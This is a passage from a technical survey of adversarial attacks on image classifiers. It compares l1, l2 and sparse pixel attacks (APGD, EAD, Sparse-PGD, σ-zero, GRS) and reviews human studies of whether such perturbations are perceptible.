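APGD does well under every norm even though it was not designed to find small perturbations. The choice of attack matters most under l1, but much of the 23-point gap comes from unusual defences. On an ordinary adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, the top five l1 attacks scored 95–97% and the top five l2 attacks 96–98%. On a network trained to resist unseen attacks, EAD scored 48% under l1, targeted APGD 68% and FMN 94%.

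No single attack is reliable on its own. Under l1, ALMA scored 96% on the ordinary network but 17% on the discontinuous one. Three implementations of FAB scored 2%, 10% and 54% on the discontinuous network under l1, and FAB did no better there under l2 or l-infinity.

An attack's implementation can affect its score more than the norm does. The l1 version of APGD scored 90.9% in its original code and about 26% in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox. The Toolbox version made five random starts at each budget instead of one, so it ran out of passes before it could try smaller budgets. On ImageNet, the original APGD scored 36.2% under l2 and 39.1% under l-infinity, while the AdvLib library's version scored 95.9% and 97.0%. Cinà and colleagues point out that the original used cross-entropy loss, while AdvLib used a loss based on score differences.

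Running times tell a similar story. With almost exactly the same number of passes, AdvLib's APGD took these times on four CIFAR-10 networks:

| Network | l1 | l2 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained, with extra augmentation | 284.2 s | 277.3 s | 6.9 s |
| Discontinuous | 53.0 s | 45.8 s | 7.2 s |
| Trained for unseen attacks | 44.8 s | 38.0 s | 6.8 s |
| Certified defence | 11.0 s | 4.1 s | 6.9 s |

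The l1 attack takes about seven seconds longer on every network except the undefended fifth, where the difference was 12 seconds. The extra seven seconds probably go to selecting coordinates and computing the projection, work that depends on the size of the images and not on the network. Using l1 adds 2% to the running time on the slowest network and nearly triples it on the fastest. The original l1-APGD code took 892 seconds on the first network in the table, three times as long as AdvLib's version, so switching to AdvLib's code saves far more time than changing the norm.

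### Whether l1 attacks still need more computation

l1 attacks do still need more passes to reach the same quality, according to the most recent comparison. Scionis and colleagues ran their combinations of attacks with 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 passes per image, choosing the combinations on 17 networks and testing them on 13 others. Their score works like the one in AttackBench, but the reference is the best result from their own pool of attacks. The last column is an average over the 13 test networks, calculated from their accuracy at the usual budgets.

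| Norm | Score with 4,000 passes | Score with 12,000 passes | Fall in robust accuracy from the extra passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| l1 | 97.83% | 98.94% | 1.5 points |
| l2 | 98.83% | 99.56% | 0.5 points |
| l-infinity | 99.29% | 99.57% | 0.1 points |

With 12,000 passes, the l1 combination gets about as close to its reference as the l2 combination does with 4,000, but not as close as the l-infinity combination does with 4,000. The comparison between norms is rough because each norm has its own reference. If the pool missed many small l1 perturbations, the true shortfall under l1 is larger than the table shows.

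Scionis and colleagues attribute the small gain under l-infinity to the attention researchers have given that norm, which has brought its attacks close to their limit even with few passes. By the same reasoning, some of the extra effort under l1 may disappear as researchers improve the attacks. But l1 attacks will still involve choosing which coordinates to change, so the search can fail in more ways.

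AutoAttack stops working on an image once an attack succeeds, so it uses fewer passes when more images are misclassified early. On the 13 test networks it used 219 to 3,682 passes per image under l1, but up to 7,006 under l2 and 6,691 under l-infinity, because the l1 budgets left few images correctly classified on most of these networks. At similar accuracy, the number of passes is almost equal. AutoAttack used 5,179 passes per image on a network that kept 52.0% accuracy under l1, and 5,073 on one that kept 51.1% under l-infinity.

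At the usual budgets, the 12,000-pass combinations matched or beat AutoAttack on all 13 test networks under l2, on 10 under l1 and on 5 under l-infinity. AutoAttack has an advantage because it targets one budget, while the combinations estimate the whole curve. AutoAttack also includes Square Attack, whereas the combinations contain only gradient attacks and so could badly overestimate the robustness of a network like the MNIST one.

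A user can save computation by starting with 4,000 passes. Extra passes can only lower a network's curve, so if the curve is already below another network's 12,000-pass curve, the first network is less robust and the user can stop. Close comparisons need all 12,000 passes, especially under l1. Between 4,000 and 12,000 passes, one CIFAR-10 network's accuracy fell from 7.0% to 4.4% under l1, but only from 57.5% to 57.4% under l-infinity.

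## Whether an l1 limit keeps the number of changed pixels small

Researchers often use an l1 budget when they want an attack to change only a few pixels. The budget favours such sparse changes but doesn't enforce them. With a budget of 12, an attacker can change 12 coordinates of a CIFAR-10 image by the full pixel range, or all 3,072 coordinates by just under one grey level. How many coordinates change depends on the curvature of the loss and on the attack.

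### Why l1 is the usual substitute for a count

The perturbations that change at most n coordinates form a non-convex set, and ordinary PGD works badly on it. The standard fix is to search the smallest convex set that contains it. If each coordinate may change by at most 1, this convex set consists of every perturbation δ whose l1 norm is at most n and whose largest single change is at most 1. The l1 limit is called a relaxation of the limit on changed coordinates because the convex set also contains perturbations that change more than n of them.

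The extra perturbations don't help the attacker when the loss is linear. Every perturbation in the set is a weighted average of corners, and its loss is the same weighted average of the losses at those corners, so no perturbation can give a higher loss than the best corner. Within the pixel range, the best corner is the full-budget l1 step described earlier, which usually moves only a few of the steepest coordinates to 0 or 1 and moves the last one by whatever budget remains.

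At each iteration, the l1 attack in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) moves toward such a corner, using binary search to find how many coordinates it can change within the budget.

Even on a linear loss, the best perturbation under an l1 limit can change many pixels. If the 1,200 steepest coordinates all have the value 0.99 and the attacker needs to raise them, each can rise by only 0.01 before reaching the maximum of 1, and the best perturbation raises all of them by that amount. If the loss is equally steep in many coordinates, a dense perturbation can also do exactly as well as a sparse one.

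### Curved losses

Suppose that 3,072 coordinates affect the loss independently and equally, that each can change by up to 1, and that the l1 budget is 12. In the table, changing one coordinate by t raises the loss by t in the linear case, by t − t²/2 if the slope falls as the coordinate moves, and by t + t²/2 if the slope grows.

| Use of the budget | Linear | Falling slope | Growing slope |
|---|---|---|---|
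| 12 coordinates by 1 | 12 | 6 | 18 |
| 24 coordinates by 0.5 | 12 | 9 | 15 |
| 3,072 coordinates by 0.0039 | 12 | 11.98 | 12.02 |

When the slopes fall, the best perturbation is the densest one, which lies between the corners of the allowed set. When they grow, the corners have a larger advantage than before. The MNIST network with learned thresholds resembles the last column, because a black pixel had no effect until it brightened past 0.3. A deep network can behave either way, depending on the image and the coordinate.

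The search method can also make a perturbation dense. A Frank-Wolfe attack repeatedly moves part of the way towards a new corner of the allowed region, so its result is an average of all the corners it has used. If each corner changes 25 coordinates and no two corners change the same one, ten iterations produce a perturbation that changes 250 coordinates.

### How many coordinates l1 attacks change

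The l1-APGD attack of Croce and Hein ends with fairly sparse perturbations. At an l1 budget of 12, its last steps change about 24 coordinates. That is two-thirds as many as the best perturbation found so far, so the best perturbation changes roughly 36. The attack doesn't limit the number of coordinates it changes, and its early perturbations change far more.

Other l1 attacks find denser perturbations. According to Zhong and Liu, Jiang and colleagues found that the l1 version of AutoAttack can fool networks with non-sparse perturbations that SLIDE misses. A developer who assumed that every strong l1 perturbation was sparse would overestimate those networks' robustness.

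The largest counts come from Cinà, Villani and colleagues, who compared EAD with their own attack, σ-zero, which tries to change as few coordinates as possible. The table gives the median number of coordinates that each attack changed to cause an error.

| Network | EAD | σ-zero |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, trained against l-infinity | 90 | 11 |
| CIFAR-10, trained against l2 | 360 | 15 |
| CIFAR-10, trained against l1 by Croce and Hein | 800 | 32 |
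| CIFAR-10, trained against l1 by Jiang and colleagues | 768 | 20 |
| ImageNet, undefended ResNet-18 | 460 | 5 |

Both attacks succeeded on every image. EAD made about two and a half to three times as many passes through the CIFAR-10 networks as σ-zero, so a lack of computation doesn't explain why it changed more pixels. EAD changed the most pixels on the two l1-trained networks, perhaps because that training removes the weaknesses that a few large changes could exploit.

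The comparison puts EAD at a disadvantage because EAD also penalises the squared l2 norm, which favours spreading the changes. Even so, minimising the l1 norm is clearly a different goal from minimising the number of changed coordinates. SparseFool, an l1 attack that treats the decision boundary as flat, gave erratic results. It changed a median of 3,070 coordinates on the l2-trained network and 69 on the network of Jiang and colleagues, so its implementation may matter as much as its norm.

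### Counting coordinates and counting pixels

Cinà, Villani and colleagues let every attack change the three colour values of a pixel independently, and they count each value as a separate coordinate. Their median of 32 changed coordinates could therefore mean 11 to 32 pixels. Zhong and Liu count pixels, so their limit of 20 pixels allows up to 60 changed coordinates.

Whether the limit counts coordinates or pixels can reverse the ranking of two attacks. With a limit of 24 coordinates and 1,000 iterations, σ-zero fooled the l-infinity-trained CIFAR-10 network in the table on 77.1% of images, compared with 66.4% for the better version of Sparse-PGD, Zhong and Liu's attack. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* tested both attacks with a limit of 20 pixels and 10,000 iterations. On nine robust CIFAR-10 networks, the better version of Sparse-PGD was stronger, leaving 6–15% accuracy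 compared with 19–37% for σ-zero.

σ-zero gains nothing by putting several colour changes in the same pixel, while an attack that counts pixels gets the second and third colours for free. σ-zero also receives no pixel limit during its search, so some of its perturbations may miss the limit by only a few pixels.

### Sparse-PGD: a mask and a list of values

Sparse-PGD writes the perturbation as δ = p · m, where p holds a proposed change for every colour value and m is a mask with a 1 for each selected pixel and a 0 for every other. To choose the mask, the attack gives each pixel a score and selects the k pixels with the highest scores. Each iteration updates both parts:

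- **Values.** Move each entry of p by 0.25 in the direction of its gradient's sign, then clip it to the pixel range.
- **Scores.** Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the scores, scale it to an l2 length of 1, and add it to the scores with a step size of 0.25√(hw), where h and w are the image's height and width. On CIFAR-10 this step size is 8.

The choice of the top k scores changes abruptly, so it has no useful gradient. The attack therefore ignores this choice when it computes the gradient for the scores. For pixel i it uses gᵢ · pᵢ · σ′(score), where gᵢ is the gradient of the loss at that pixel, pᵢ is the proposed change to the pixel, and σ′ is the derivative of the sigmoid function. A pixel's score rises if its proposed change would raise the loss.

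For example, three grey pixels might have scores of 2, 1.5 and −1, proposed changes of 0.5, 0.6 and −0.4, and loss slopes of 0.1, 0.8 and −0.2. If only one pixel may change, the mask selects the first because it has the highest score. A score step of length 1 changes the scores to 2.07, 2.47 and −0.79, so the mask switches to the second pixel, whose proposed change has a larger predicted effect on the loss.

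The attack has two versions. One includes the mask in the gradient for the values, so only the selected pixels' values change. The other leaves the mask out, so every value moves by 0.25 and unselected pixels already have useful values when the mask selects them. Zhong and Liu run both versions because each works better on some networks.

They tested the parts of the attack on the network that Jiang and colleagues had trained against l1 attacks, with a limit of 20 pixels:

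| Version of the attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary PGD with projection onto the pixel limit | 49.4% |
| Separate values and mask, without continuous scores | 58.0% |
| Continuous scores added | 33.9% |
| Random new scores when the mask gets stuck | 18.1% |

Splitting the perturbation weakened the attack at first. The attack improved because its scores could change gradually and because random redraws let it leave a poor set of pixels.

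The only l1 attack in Zhong and Liu's comparison is SparseFool. On the network that Croce and Hein trained against l1 attacks, accuracy was 65.4% under SparseFool and 17.9% under Sparse-PGD. On an undefended network, it was 17.5% and 0.0%. SparseFool has no fixed pixel limit, so Zhong and Liu had to cut its finished perturbations down to 20 pixels, which removed changes the attack had relied on. The gap shows that trimming an l1 perturbation is a poor way to meet a pixel limit, but not how well a better l1 attack would have done.

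### σ-zero: a smooth count

σ-zero has no fixed limit. It minimises a loss plus a smooth approximation of the count, divided by the number of coordinates d:

L(x + δ, y) + (1/d) · Σ δᵢ²/(δᵢ² + σ), with σ = 0.001.

While the network classifies the image correctly, L is the correct class's score minus the highest wrong class's score, plus 1. Once the network misclassifies the image, L is zero and only the number of changed pixels affects the search, so the attack doesn't need to tune a penalty weight.

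Each term of the smooth count is 0 for an unchanged coordinate and approaches 1 for a large change. A change of 0.5 counts as 0.996, a change of 0.1 as 0.91 and a change of one grey level as 0.015. Twelve full changes have a smooth count of 12. Spreading the same l1 budget over the whole image raises it to 46, so the smooth count penalises spreading, unlike the l1 norm. But 46 is still far below the true count of 3,072 changed coordinates.

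The smooth count also can't set a change to exactly zero. For very small changes its slope is proportional to the change, as with a squared l2 penalty, so it shrinks them without removing them. σ-zero therefore adds a threshold τ, which starts at 0.3. Each iteration works as follows:

1. Compute the gradient of the whole objective and scale it so that its largest entry is 1.
2. Take a step of size η, which starts at 1 and shrinks during the run, and clip the result to the pixel range.
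3. Set every change smaller than τ to zero.
4. Raise τ by 0.01η if the network is now wrong, and lower it by the same amount if it is still right.

The attack keeps the successful perturbation that changes the fewest coordinates. Cinà, Villani and colleagues tested a version that used a smooth approximation of the number of changed coordinates but no threshold to remove small changes. Its median perturbation changed over 3,000 of the 3,072 coordinates on both networks they tested. With the threshold, the median fell to 32 on one network and 20 on the other. Replacing the l1 norm with a closer approximation of the count was therefore not enough to make the perturbations sparse, and most of the reduction came from removing small changes.

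### Why the gradient is less reliable for full pixel changes

An attack with a pixel limit has to decide which pixels to change, and each selected pixel may then change completely. Gradients describe small changes much better than large ones. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* gives a bound on the error. Let m be the correct class score minus the highest wrong score, so that the attacker wants m below zero. Let g be the slopes of m for one pixel with C colour values, and v the change to that pixel. The gradient predicts that m will change by g·v. If the pixel's slopes change by at most λ for each unit the pixel moves, the true change Δm satisfies

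|Δm − g·v| ≤ λ‖v‖₂²/2 ≤ λC/2.

This follows from changing the pixel gradually, by tv as t goes from 0 to 1. At each t, the pixel's slopes have changed by at most λt‖v‖₂, which alters the rate of change of m by at most λt‖v‖₂². Integrating from t = 0 to t = 1 gives at most λ‖v‖₂²/2. No colour value can change by more than 1, so ‖v‖₂² is at most C.

For a grey pixel with a slope of −0.2 and λ = 1, the effect of different changes is:

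| Change to the pixel | Predicted change in m | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | −0.0063 | 0.0005 |
| 0.1 | −0.02 | 0.005 |
| 1 | −0.2 | 0.5 |

The error is at most 8% of the prediction for a change of 8/255, but it can be two and a half times the prediction for a full change, so a full change may push m the wrong way. An l1 attack can also end with full changes, but it builds them up in shorter steps and computes a new gradient after each one, whereas an attack that swaps whole pixels has to estimate the effect of the full change before making it.

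Zhong, Huang and Liu (2025) describe a related problem in training in *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing*. They find that the loss is more craggy when the attack limits the number of changed pixels than when it limits the l1, l2 or l-infinity norm.

The bound shows only how large the error could be, because λ is unknown and common networks are smooth only in pieces. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* therefore measured the true effect of adding single pixels during a search. The correlation between predicted and true effects was 0.10 to 0.28 on the nine robust CIFAR-10 networks, but only −0.21 to 0.04 on five ImageNet networks. For the top 0.1% of candidate pixels on one robust ImageNet network, the average effect on m was predicted to be −0.074 but was actually +0.020, so adding them made the attack worse on average.

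Some uses of the gradient were more reliable. A colour pixel has eight extreme settings, with each colour channel at 0 or 1. The setting given by the signs of the gradient was the best of the eight in 26–36% of cases on the nine CIFAR-10 networks, compared with 12.5% by chance. On the four robust ImageNet networks, ranking pixels by the gradient worked much better for removing pixels (rank correlations of 0.63–0.65) than for adding them (0.06–0.12).

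### Gradient-guided Random Search

Gradient-guided Random Search (GRS), the attack in the same 2026 paper, uses the gradient for suggestions and the true loss for decisions. It starts from k random pixels with random values. Each step then has these parts:

1. Draw some of the changed pixels to remove, favouring those that seem to contribute least.
2. Draw the same number of unchanged pixels to add, favouring those with the largest predicted effect.
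3. Set each new pixel's colours to 0 or 1 according to the signs of their slopes.
4. Run the network and keep the swap only if m has fallen. After a failure, do not propose the same pixels again until a swap succeeds, unless the attack runs out of pixels to propose.

The number of pixels swapped starts at 80% of k and falls during the run. A temperature T controls how closely the draws follow the gradient's ranking. The probability of drawing a pixel is proportional to e^(z/T), where z is how many standard deviations its score is above the average. For additions, T is 4, so a pixel two standard deviations above the average is 1.6 times as likely to be drawn as an average one. For removals, T is 1 because the ranking is more reliable, and a pixel that far above the average is 7.4 times as likely to be drawn.

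The standard ensemble, Sparse-AutoAttack, combines both versions of Sparse-PGD with Sparse-RS, a random search that uses no gradients. The table shows robust accuracy on four networks, with a limit of 20 pixels on CIFAR-10 and 50 on ImageNet. The Sparse-PGD column shows the result from the better of the two versions.

| Network | Sparse-PGD | Sparse-RS | Ensemble | GRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity-trained ResNet-18 | 10.0% | 9.2% | 7.6% | 5.0% |
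| CIFAR-10, l2-trained ResNet-18 | 5.8% | 10.9% | 4.7% | 6.4% |
| CIFAR-10, trained against Sparse-PGD | 80.5% | 61.4% | 61.3% | 58.0% |
| ImageNet, l-infinity-trained transformer | 30.5% | 40.3% | 28.4% | 26.4% |

GRS fell more than a percentage point behind the ensemble in only one of the 18 main settings, the l2-trained network. In eight of the others, GRS had a statistically significant advantage. If a backward pass takes as much compute as two forward passes, GRS uses the equivalent of 30,000 forward passes per image and the ensemble up to 70,000.

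Checking the true loss contributes more to GRS's strength than following the gradient does. When GRS accepted every swap, as Sparse-PGD accepts every update, accuracy under attack rose by 11.5 to 29.2 points in five CIFAR-10 settings. Accuracy rose by only 1.3 to 5.9 points when an earlier version of GRS, which was about as strong on CIFAR-10, stopped using the gradient entirely.

A simple model helps explain the difference. Suppose 50 of an image's 1,024 pixels are useful to the attacker, who may change 20 pixels and needs at least 10 of them to be useful. If the gradient carries no information, an attack that accepts every step succeeds at most once in about 70 million steps. An attack that tries random swaps and keeps only those that help succeeds after about 300 tries, because it keeps every useful pixel it finds.

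### When an l1 budget can replace a pixel count

No coordinate can change by more than 1, so changing n coordinates uses an l1 budget of at most n. A network that resists every l1 perturbation of size 12 therefore also resists any change to 12 coordinates, or to four whole colour pixels. Covering 20 pixels this way requires resisting every l1 perturbation of size 60, which is much harder than resisting changes to 20 pixels because the same budget also allows a change of about five grey levels in every coordinate. The guarantee also depends on the network's true l1 robustness, and accuracy measured under attack is only an upper bound on that.

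l1 training does help somewhat beyond four pixels. Zhong and Liu found that the two l1-trained networks were the most robust to 20-pixel attacks among the networks not trained against such attacks. They kept about 17% accuracy, compared with 14.1% for the best l2-trained network and 6.7% for the best l-infinity-trained one. Networks trained directly against Sparse-PGD kept 36.2% and 61.7%. As the earlier AutoAttack results showed, protection hardly carries over in the other direction.

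An attack designed to change few coordinates is also a poor test of l1 robustness. Earlier researchers checked l1 results with the Pointwise Attack, a gradient-free method of this kind. On Croce and Hein's 12 CIFAR-10 networks, accuracy was 8 to 30 percentage points higher under the Pointwise Attack than under the l1 version of Square Attack, which also uses no gradients.

An l1 limit is a useful substitute for a limit on the number of changed pixels when a developer wants some protection against sparse changes and needs a convex set for fast training, or when the total change matters more than how many pixels change. An l1 attack can also produce a first sparse candidate for another attack to refine. To find out whether a network resists changes to 20 pixels, a tester should use an attack with a 20-pixel limit, such as GRS or Sparse-AutoAttack, and count pixels rather than coordinates.

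## Whether a small or sparse perturbation is imperceptible

A perturbation δ is imperceptible if people cannot tell that the image has changed. Whether they can tell depends on who looks, for how long, how large the image is displayed and whether they can see the original. The lp norm of δ depends only on the magnitudes of its entries. In a row of four pixels, the changes (0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.1, −0.1, 0.1, −0.1) have the same lp norm for every p, but the first slightly brightens the row and the second adds stripes.

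### Tests with observers

Researchers have put the question to observers in several ways:

- **Same or different.** Göpfert, Artelt and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial attacks hidden in plain sight*, showed 35 people 240 pairs of photographs for five seconds each and asked whether the two were identical. A third of the pairs were.
- **Altered or unaltered.** Participants judge one image at a time, without the original. This is closer to the position of someone who checks incoming images.
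- **Choice from a pair.** Participants pick the altered image of two, so guessing gives 50%.
- **Rating.** Participants score how modified each image looks. Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, call an attack imperceptible if the average scores of altered and real images differ by no more than a set tolerance, for which they use 0.2.
- **Just-noticeable difference.** Participants increase a change until they first see it.

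A detection rate means little without the false alarm rate. An observer who labels 40% of both altered and unaltered images as altered can't tell them apart. Inattentive participants also make a perturbation seem harder to notice than it is. *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological* (2022) guards against this by showing two obviously different photographs in every tenth trial. Its 50 participants detected perturbations aimed at the visual cortex with 51% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

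A small study can also miss a real difference, so Fazlija and colleagues set a tolerance and calculate how many participants a study needs. They tested six attacks without a norm limit with 346 participants, and none was imperceptible. Three of the attacks change colours and three use image generators.

### The case for each norm and its counterexamples

An l-infinity budget of 8/255 keeps every change faint, since no coordinate moves by more than eight grey levels. But faint noise can show up as grain in a clear sky, which has almost no variation. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) argues that how large a perturbation looks to people also depends on how many pixels change, which the l-infinity norm does not measure.

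Large changes use up an l2 budget quickly, because doubling a change quadruples its contribution to the squared norm. But a budget of 0.5 still lets an attacker change all three colours of one CIFAR-10 pixel by 74 grey levels, enough to make an isolated dot stand out on a plain wall.

An l1 budget lets the attacker leave most of the image untouched, but a budget of 12 is enough to turn eight mid-grey pixels white. These pixels might go unnoticed in a picture of gravel, but they would be visible as bright dots on a plain grey wall.

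A change with a large norm isn't necessarily obvious, either. *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* (Sharif, Bauer and Reiter, 2018) gives two examples of CIFAR-10 photographs that look much the same after a slight shift or rotation. The altered images are at an l2 distance of at least 15.8 from the originals, more than 30 times the usual budget.

### Just-noticeable changes under different norms

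If some lp norm matched human vision, all just-noticeable changes to a photograph would have the same size in that norm. Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* with photographs of a panda, a macaw and a cat, each 299 by 299 pixels. Participants pressed an arrow key to strengthen a change until they first noticed it, and they could go back to the original at any time. Of 68 people recruited online, 42 passed all four attention checks, in which the image suddenly became very noisy at a known step.

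Each participant saw ten kinds of change to each photograph. Two came from gradient attacks, and the other eight moved chosen coordinates by equal amounts towards the middle of the pixel range. The table gives four of the median results for the panda, in grey levels. The l2 norms and 3-norms follow from the medians, assuming the fast gradient attack changed every coordinate equally.

| Change to the panda photograph | Coordinates changed | Change in each | l1 | l2 | 3-norm |
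|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient attack | 268,203 | about 4 | 1,068,581 | 2,063 | 257 |
| 96 scattered pixels | 288 | 31 | 8,928 | 526 | 205 |
| Central square | 30,603 | 6 | 183,618 | 1,050 | 188 |
| Whole image | 268,203 | 9.5 | 2,547,929 | 4,920 | 613 |

The l1 norm varies by a factor of 285 between rows, the l2 norm by about 9, the largest single change by about 8, and the 3-norm by about 3. Across all their data, Sen and colleagues also found that the 3-norm was the best approximation among the measures they tried, though it still varied a lot.

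People noticed a change to the central square sooner than a change to the whole image, although the square contains only a ninth as many coordinates. Sen and colleagues suspect that the square's border made the change noticeable. Many participants never noticed a change to a single pixel's red value, even when it was 128 grey levels.

On the cat photograph, people noticed a change to 288 red values at a median of 37 grey levels when the values were around the eyes, and at 62 when they were scattered at random. At equal strength, the two perturbations change the same number of coordinates by the same amount. They therefore have the same lp norm for every p, so no threshold on any of these norms can account for the difference.

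The experiment used only three photographs, and switching back and forth between versions makes small changes easier to see. The exact thresholds probably do not apply to a person who sees one image briefly, but where a change falls should still matter.

### Whether people still recognise the image

Sharif and colleagues instead tested whether a perturbation within a set limit can change what people think the image shows. They split 399 participants between three studies, one for each limit. In each study, separate groups labelled unaltered images, images from an attack meant to fool only the network, and images altered to mislead people as well. The table gives the share of correct labels.

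| Limit and images | Unaltered | Meant to fool the network | Meant to mislead people too |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 5% of pixels, MNIST digits | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| l2 norm of 6, CIFAR-10 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| l-infinity norm of 0.1, CIFAR-10 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

A member of the team edited the digit images by hand, for instance by changing a few strokes' worth of pixels. The results show that perturbations within the same budget can differ greatly in their effect on people. The l2 budget here was 12 times the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 0.5, and the l-infinity budget was about three times the usual 8/255, so the results do not establish that the usual budgets are large enough to mislead anyone.

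*The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015) studied sparse changes to MNIST digits. In one of its experiments, 203 people labelled 95% of the samples correctly. This does not show that the changes were invisible, since someone can recognise a 7 and still see stray dots around it.

### Detection rates at common l-infinity budgets

Newer studies test visibility directly, but their results for the usual budget of 8/255 conflict. In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), 330 people judged 224-by-224-pixel photographs of birds. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) tested M-Attack-V2, an attack on models that process both images and text. *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025) used photographs of faces.

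| Images and task | Detected at 8/255 | Detected at 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Birds, one image at a time | over 80% | not tested |
| M-Attack-V2, one image at a time | 27.4% | 42% |
| Faces, choice from a pair | 60.8% | 88.3% |

The last row has a different baseline because guessing gives 50% correct. If people guess whenever they see no difference, a score of 60.8% means they saw a difference in about 22% of pairs, and 88.3% means they saw one in about 77%.

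Changes were easier to detect in the bird study because participants first saw examples of altered and unaltered images, and then saw each photograph in five versions, with changes of 0, 1, 2, 4 and 8 grey levels. Most answers were still correct at 4 grey levels (4/255). The attacks and images also differed between the studies, so 8/255 is not a general threshold of visibility.

Attacks with the same budget can differ in how noticeable their changes are. In a second experiment with M-Attack-V2, ten people saw 40 images from four attacks, all at 16/255, and picked the 20 that looked most altered. They picked 84% of the images from one attack, 54% from another and about 30% from each of the other two. All 40 images were altered and each person had to pick half of them, so the rates had to average 50%. The rates can therefore be used to rank the attacks, but not to estimate how often people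 would notice each one.

### Computed scores: SSIM and LPIPS

Because human studies are slow, many papers report image-similarity scores instead. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares small windows of two images and averages the results. For each window it multiplies three factors:

- **Brightness:** (2ab + C₁)/(a² + b² + C₁), where a and b are the mean values.
- **Contrast:** (2st + C₂)/(s² + t² + C₂), where s and t are the standard deviations.
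- **Structure:** (v + C₃)/(st + C₃), where v is the covariance of the two windows.

The small constants in SSIM keep its fractions stable when a window is dark or flat. Identical images score 1. With the usual constants, noise of plus or minus eight grey levels lowers the score of a flat window to about 0.48, but it lowers the score of a textured window with a standard deviation of 0.2 (on a 0-to-1 pixel scale) only to about 0.99. SSIM therefore partly reflects the fact that noise is easier to see on a clear sky than on gravel, whereas any lp norm of the noise is the same in both cases.

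SSIM fails as a test of whether a change is visible. Sharif and colleagues found an SSIM of 0.89 between pictures of two different animals, but only 0.77 between one of those pictures and a noisy copy of it. Slightly rotating or shifting a CIFAR-10 photograph gave an SSIM of 0.36. Sen and colleagues found that different kinds of change became noticeable at different SSIM values.

Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS) passes both images through a trained neural network and compares the activations in several layers. It weights the differences to fit human judgements of which of two distorted patches looks closer to an original. A score of zero means no measured difference. LPIPS may be unreliable for adversarial perturbations because they are designed to disturb a network's activations. Sen and colleagues used a simpler score, the distance between activations in the last hidden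 layer of a classifier. For just-noticeable changes to the macaw, the median distance was 1.8 for scattered red dots and 13.6 for a PGD perturbation, although people found both equally hard to see.

*RAID* (2025), a set of altered images for testing detectors of AI-generated pictures, reports both scores for three l-infinity budgets:

| Budget | SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 0.85 | 0.09 |
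| 16/255 | 0.63 | 0.24 |
| 32/255 | 0.47 | 0.40 |

*RAID* states that it does not call any of these perturbations imperceptible based on such scores. The scores also vary between image datasets. *Hide and Seek* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2022) reports an SSIM of 0.957 and an LPIPS of 0.005 for PGD, also at 8/255. In the same comparison, Carlini and Wagner's l2 attack scored 0.996 and 0.0002.

Liu and colleagues computed 24 scores for 20 attacks and collected more than 30,000 human annotations. Half of the attacks plant a hidden trigger during training instead of perturbing an input to a trained network. People could see most of the attacks. Some scores gave useful guidance, but a significant gap remained between measured image quality and what people noticed.

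### Sparsity and smoothness for p between 1 and 2

Duhme and colleagues measured how the norm affects sparsity and smoothness, two properties that researchers often associate with imperceptibility. A perturbation is smooth when neighbouring pixels change by similar amounts. They varied p from 1 to 2 in steps of 0.05 and also tested p = 1.01. They attacked five convolutional networks and four transformers, using images from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, a flower dataset and a German traffic sign dataset. They tested each combination with and without adversarial training, and matched the perturbation budgets so that the attacks reduced accuracy by the same amount.

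Their two sparsity measures give little weight to tiny changes, unlike the l0 count. The Hoyer measure of a perturbation with N coordinates is

(√N − ‖δ‖₁/‖δ‖₂)/(√N − 1).

The Hoyer measure is 0 when all changes are equally large and 1 when only one coordinate changes. For the perturbation (0.3, −0.4, 0, 0) it is 0.60. Replacing the zeros with changes of 0.001 doubles the l0 count but barely changes the Hoyer measure. The Gini index, which economists use for wealth inequality, measures how unequally the total change is distributed across coordinates. It is 0.54 for the same perturbation.

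Two of the three smoothness measures blur the perturbation or remove its fine detail, at several strengths, and record how much it changes. A smooth perturbation changes little. The third measure predicts each value from the values and slopes of its neighbours and records the error.

Smoothness rose with p and levelled off at about 1.4. Sparsity generally fell, most steeply between 1.4 and 1.8, but had a peak near 1.3. To find the best compromise, Duhme and colleagues rescaled every measure to run from 0 to 1 and chose the p that maximized the lowest score. The best values clustered around 1.3 for convolutional networks and were often 1.4 to 1.5 for transformers. One transformer's average best p rose from 1.3 to 1.7 after adversarial training. Overall, they recommend a p between 1.3 and 1.5.

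This result is partly an artifact of the rescaling. If smoothness is lowest at p = 1 and sparsity is lowest at p = 2, both ends score 0, so some value in between must score highest, however small the actual differences are. Duhme and colleagues also rescaled the curves separately for each measure, network and dataset, so a change in the Hoyer measure from 0.80 to 0.82 could count as much as one from 0.2 to 0.8. The smoothness formulas do not divide by the perturbation's size, so halving a perturbation makes it count as smoother. Some of the rise in smoothness with p may therefore come from smaller perturbations.

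The paper uses l1-APGD at p = 1 and Auto-Frank-Wolfe, an adaptive Frank-Wolfe attack, above p = 1, but it contradicts itself on how this switch affects sparsity. One passage describes l1-APGD's perturbations as less sparse than those at p = 1.01, and a later one describes them as more sparse by the same measures. The paper also reports that l1-APGD changed more pixels on most networks. The switch can't explain the peak at p = 1.3, because the values on either side of it come from the same algorithm.

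The study had no human observers, so its recommended range describes a compromise between computed properties and is not evidence that people find such perturbations harder to see. On adversarially trained networks, attacks with p near 1 had to change almost every pixel, which casts further doubt on the idea that an l1 attack leaves most of an image untouched.

### Hiding changes where the image varies

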